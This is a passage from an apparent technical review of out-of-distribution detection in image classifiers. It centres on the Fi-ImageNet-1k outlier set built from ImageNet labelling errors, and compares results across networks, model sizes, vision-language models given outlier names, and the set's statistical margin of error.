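The paper defends the images by arguing that they rank models in broadly the same order as older benchmarks do, and suggests that researchers may not need a separate outlier set at all. The four transformers do keep the same order. But this defence assumes that the older benchmarks predict performance in real use, which the paper itself questions at the start.

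### ImageNet's mislabelled photographs

Fi-ImageNet-1k, which Rozumnyi and colleagues built from labelling errors, uses real photographs instead. It draws on *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, for which Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) had seven trained annotators relabel all 50,000 ImageNet-1k validation images. The relabelling left 2,597 images unassigned to any of the 1,000 classes, with 474 marked "no ImageNet-1k class" and 2,123 marked "uncertain".

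Rozumnyi and colleagues then checked each of these images in three stages:

1. Two annotators judged the image separately. Each saw a description written by GPT-5.4, an OpenAI language model, and the results of a reverse image search. They also saw the original label, the known classes that an image-text model ranked closest, and the known classes that earlier annotators had often confused with that label.
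2. If the two agreed that it was an outlier, that it showed a known class or that it was ambiguous, the verdict was final.
3. If they disagreed, a third annotator joined them for a joint review. An image without full agreement counted as ambiguous.

To count as an outlier, an image had to show something the annotators could name, with no known object visible. The check produced 655 outliers, 962 images that showed a known class and 980 ambiguous ones. Rozumnyi and colleagues returned the 962 to the known set and left out the ambiguous images, so the known set has 48,365 images.

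The outliers include a tayra labelled as a weasel, a black-footed cat labelled as a lynx and a diesel locomotive labelled as an electric one. The annotators marked 358 of the 655 outliers as close siblings like these. The other 297 resemble their labels only loosely, such as a cloud-filled sky labelled "wool" or a hexagonal pattern labelled "honeycomb".

The shared origin limits differences in resolution, compression and style, though Rozumnyi and colleagues acknowledge that some differences in appearance may remain. Animals make up 58% of the outliers.

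### One network, many outlier sets

EVA02-L, the large transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, was the most accurate of the eight supervised networks in the main comparison. The table gives its results, all with ImageNet-1k as the known set. FPR95 is the share of outliers accepted as known. The cleaned older sets are samples from eleven benchmarks after the NINCO team removed known objects.

| Outliers | Images | Best FPR95 | Best AUROC |
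|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 10,000 | 1.2% | 99.8% |
| OpenImage-O | 17,632 | 5.8% | 98.8% |
| Older sets, cleaned | 2,715 | 12.2% | 97.4% |
| NINCO | 5,879 | 16.9% | 96.7% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 31,802 | 18.8% | 96.2% |
| SSB-hard | 49,000 | 33.1% | 92.7% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 655 | 65.0% | 84.2% |

The detector accepts about one in 80 plants but almost two in three of the mislabelled photographs. AUROC falls less sharply because it compares each outlier with every known image, while FPR95 counts any outlier that the detector rates as more familiar than the least familiar 5% of known images.

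The detector would catch 229 of the 655 outliers and wrongly flag about 2,400 known images, so about one flag in 12 would be correct. This mixture of outliers and known images is close to the one that ImageNet's collectors gathered.

Each figure is optimistic because it comes from the best of 21 scores for that set, whereas someone deploying a detector has to choose one score before meeting the outliers. The ViM score did best on the plants, and the Mahalanobis distance on normalised features did best on Fi-ImageNet-1k. On the hardest older set, IN1k-OOD, the best FPR95 is 48.2%, which is 16.8 points lower than on Fi-ImageNet-1k. With a single score for both sets, the gap shrinks to 12.0 points because the older set's result gets worse. The choice of score matters less on the hardest images, where plain MSP already gives 70.5%.

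Ranking the sets by a detector's own results can't show that closeness causes the decline. The Semantic Shift Benchmark (SSB) is a more independent test because it divides outlier classes into an easy and a hard half by their distance from the known classes in WordNet, the category tree behind ImageNet. *In or Out?* found known classes in 53.4% of the images sampled from the easy half and 41.6% of those from the hard half. On the cleaned samples, EVA02-L accepted 7.3% of the easy outliers and 24.0% of the hard ones, so closer outliers were much harder to detect. ID contamination had hidden most of this difference on the full sets, where EVA02-L accepted 30.0% of the easy half and 33.1% of the hard half.

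An average can also hide complete failures on particular classes. *In or Out?* reports results by class for a ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet-21k, using the Mahalanobis distance.

| Outlier class | Known class it resembles | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Galápagos fur seal | Sea lion | 98% |
| Cat-faced spider | Barn spider | 91% |
| Donut | Bagel | 84% |
| Chicken quesadilla | Burrito | 73% |
| Spaghetti bolognese | Carbonara | 69% |

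This detector had the best average FPR95 in that study, yet it accepted nearly every fur seal image as in-distribution. Its decline is gradual only in the sense that it fails this way on a larger share of classes as the outliers get closer.

### Larger models

Larger networks with broader pretraining nearly eliminated errors on the plants but helped much less on the mislabelled photographs. The figures below are again the best FPR95 out of 21 scores.

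| Network | Parameters | Plants | NINCO | Fi-ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-1k only | 26 million | 31.4% | 59.4% | 80.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 87 million | 1.5% | 24.2% | 69.0% |
| EVA02-L | 305 million | 1.2% | 16.9% | 65.0% |
| DINOv2-g, frozen | 1.1 billion | 0.9% | 29.3% | 68.7% |
| DINOv3-7B, frozen | 6.7 billion | 1.4% | 18.1% | 64.4% |

DINOv3-7B accepted 96% fewer of the plant outliers than the ResNet-50 did, 70% fewer of those in NINCO and only 20% fewer of those in Fi-ImageNet-1k. It has about 22 times as many parameters as EVA02-L and improved on it by 0.6 points. The two models also differ in their pretraining and in whether they were fine-tuned, so the comparison doesn't isolate size. Barkley and colleagues varied size alone and found large gains on ImageNet-200 from the small DINOv3 to the large one, but they tested easier outliers.

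DINOv3-7B's result also depends on the choice of score. The 64.4% comes from a relative Mahalanobis distance on normalised features, which subtracts an image's distance to the training data as a whole. With the plain Mahalanobis distance, the same network accepted 93.0% of the outliers.

Rozumnyi and colleagues extended the comparison to 30 classifiers, the smallest with 5.3 million parameters, and none scored above 64.4%. In seven pairs of classifiers with the same architecture, the one first pretrained on ImageNet-21k always scored higher, by an average of 4.7 points. In similar pairs tested by Müller and Hein, this pretraining raised scores on five older outlier sets by 13 to 20 points when features were normalised. Broad pretraining therefore still helps with close outliers, but by much less.

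### Supplying the names of the outliers

A high error rate could mean that the network's features don't distinguish a tayra from a weasel, or that they do but the detector lacks the information that this difference marks an outlier. Rozumnyi and colleagues separated these explanations by testing eight vision-language models, which match images with text as CLIP does. Giving CLIP the names of the CIFAR outlier classes had greatly improved its scores, and the new experiment does the same with 1,000 known classes and several lists of extra names.

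Let $t_c$ be the vector for a known name, $\hat t_m$ the vector for an extra name and $\cos(x,t)$ the similarity between an image and a name. The score is the share of the total that falls on known names:

$$s(x)=\frac{\sum_c e^{\cos(x,t_c)/\tau}}{\sum_c e^{\cos(x,t_c)/\tau}+\sum_m e^{\cos(x,\hat t_m)/\tau}}$$

The constant $\tau$ is 0.01, so tiny differences in similarity have a large effect. Suppose the photograph of the Denison barb has a similarity of 0.25 with "electric ray", and ignore the other known names. This number and the other similarities below are invented.

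| Extra name | Similarity to the photograph | Share on the known name |
|---|---|---|
| "rainbow" | 0.20 | 0.993 |
| "tiger barb" | 0.27 | 0.119 |
| "Denison barb" | 0.30 | 0.007 |

An unrelated name leaves the image looking known. The name of a close relative exposes it almost as well as the correct one.

One list has 5,000 WordNet terms very unlike the known names. Another has about 19,600 names, which GPT-5.4 generated when asked for 20 easily confused siblings of each known class. A third has 500 names from EOE, an earlier method that prompts a language model for likely outliers. The last has the correct names of the outliers, which are 522 names for Fi-ImageNet-1k and NINCO's own class names for NINCO. The figures are FPR95 averaged over the eight models.

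| Extra names | Plants | NINCO | Fi-ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, top probability only | 41.8% | 60.9% | 79.7% |
| WordNet terms | 1.2% | 44.9% | 74.6% |
| EOE | 29.8% | 46.8% | 70.2% |
| Generated siblings | 40.4% | 50.4% | 58.6% |
| WordNet terms and siblings | 5.2% | 40.7% | 58.8% |
| Correct names | – | 5.3% | 13.8% |

The WordNet list makes the models nearly perfect on the plants but barely helps on the mislabelled photographs, while the generated siblings do the reverse. Success on distant outliers therefore doesn't carry over to close ones, even with the same network, because each kind of outlier requires different names. Longer lists don't solve this. With up to 138 generated siblings per known class, the average on Fi-ImageNet-1k rose to 60.9%, possibly because some of the extra names also match known images.

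Using the correct names cut the error from 58.6% to 13.8%. For the best model, SigLIP2-g, it fell from 51.3% to 6.0%. Rozumnyi and colleagues conclude that the features are good enough and that the list of names was what was missing. This is well supported for the strongest models, because the names did not change the image features. It is less true of the smaller CLIP model, ViT-B/16, which still accepted 33.6% of outliers.

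However, supplying the correct names also changes the task, as Li and colleagues warned of such methods. Choosing the right name from 1,000 known classes and 522 others is ordinary classification. The set also includes only images that could be named, which favours a method based on names. The experiment therefore shows that the features contain information separating most outliers from the known classes, but a detector built using only known images may be unable to find it.

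Networks trained on labels show a similar result with fur seals. According to *In or Out?*, a ViT that classifies all of ImageNet-21k labeled 92% of the Galápagos fur seal pictures "fur seal" and only 6% "sea lion". A ViT with the same kind of pretraining, used as a detector for the 1,000 classes, accepted 98% of the pictures as in-distribution. A network can evidently learn to tell the animals apart, but whether a fur seal is an outlier also depends on whether "sea lion" is meant to include fur seals, which the detector's score does not determine.

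This result limits both main explanations for the high scores on distant outliers, which are rich features and familiarity from pretraining. Rich features place a house number or an unknown plant far from the known classes, so distance is enough to reject it. A tayra differs from a weasel in only a few details, and these don't stand out because photographs of weasels also differ from each other in pose, light and background. Familiarity from pretraining doesn't fix this by itself, because the vision-language models seem to have already learned most of the outlier classes but to have used what they learned only when given the class names.

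Class names can't help a detector if the model never learned the objects they refer to. *ICONIC-444* (2026) presents a dataset of 3.1 million industrial images and tests three CLIP-based detectors on a task chosen for its simplicity. CLIP was weak at both classifying the known images and detecting outliers, which the paper attributes to the model having seen few such images in pretraining.

### Ambiguous images and a small sample

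Some close outliers are hard for people too. Volkov and colleagues' annotators were not wildlife experts, and according to the paper, even experts find species-level distinctions notoriously difficult. In one example, two desert snakes look nearly identical to non-experts, and the annotators settled the label by tracing the photograph to a biologist in Utah. A detector has only the pixels to go on. In their check, Rozumnyi and colleagues found that 197 of the 474 images the first annotators had marked as showing no known class did show one.

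The researchers discarded the 980 ambiguous images, but some certified labels may still depend on evidence from outside the picture. Two results suggest that such cases are a minority. The correct names brought SigLIP2-g down to 6.0%, or about 39 images, which would have been impossible if many images were undecidable from their pixels. Without extra names, the vision-language models accepted 75.6% of the looser mistakes, such as the sky labelled as wool, compared with 83.1% of the close siblings, although a person would seldom confuse a sky with wool. Rozumnyi and colleagues give no human score for the task, so the lowest error a detector could reach remains unknown.

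The networks may also have learned these mistakes from the original labels. The training photographs were collected in much the same way, so some probably have the same labelling errors, and a network trained on tayras labelled as weasels would therefore accept a new tayra. Volkov and colleagues checked only the validation images, so the size of this effect is unknown.

The set is also small. For a fixed detector and threshold, each outlier is either accepted or rejected, so the standard error of FPR95 over $n$ images is

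$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}\le\frac{1}{2\sqrt{n}}$$

where $p$ is the true share accepted. With 655 images the limit is 1.95 points, which puts the 95% margin of error below 3.9 points. Rozumnyi and colleagues confirmed the estimate by drawing 1,000 random samples of 655 images from each of the other sets. The average over the samples was never more than 0.13 points from the result on the full set.

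A margin of 3.9 points is small compared with the 48-point gap between Fi-ImageNet-1k and NINCO, but it is too wide to rank EVA02-L and DINOv3-7B, which are 0.6 points apart. The best two scores for a network differ by at most 2.8 points, so which one comes first may be partly due to chance. The margin accounts only for chance in the choice of images. The 655 photographs are outliers that had already fooled a person, so 65% estimates how often EVA02-L accepts that kind of outlier. A system that receives mostly unrelated pictures would make far fewer errors.
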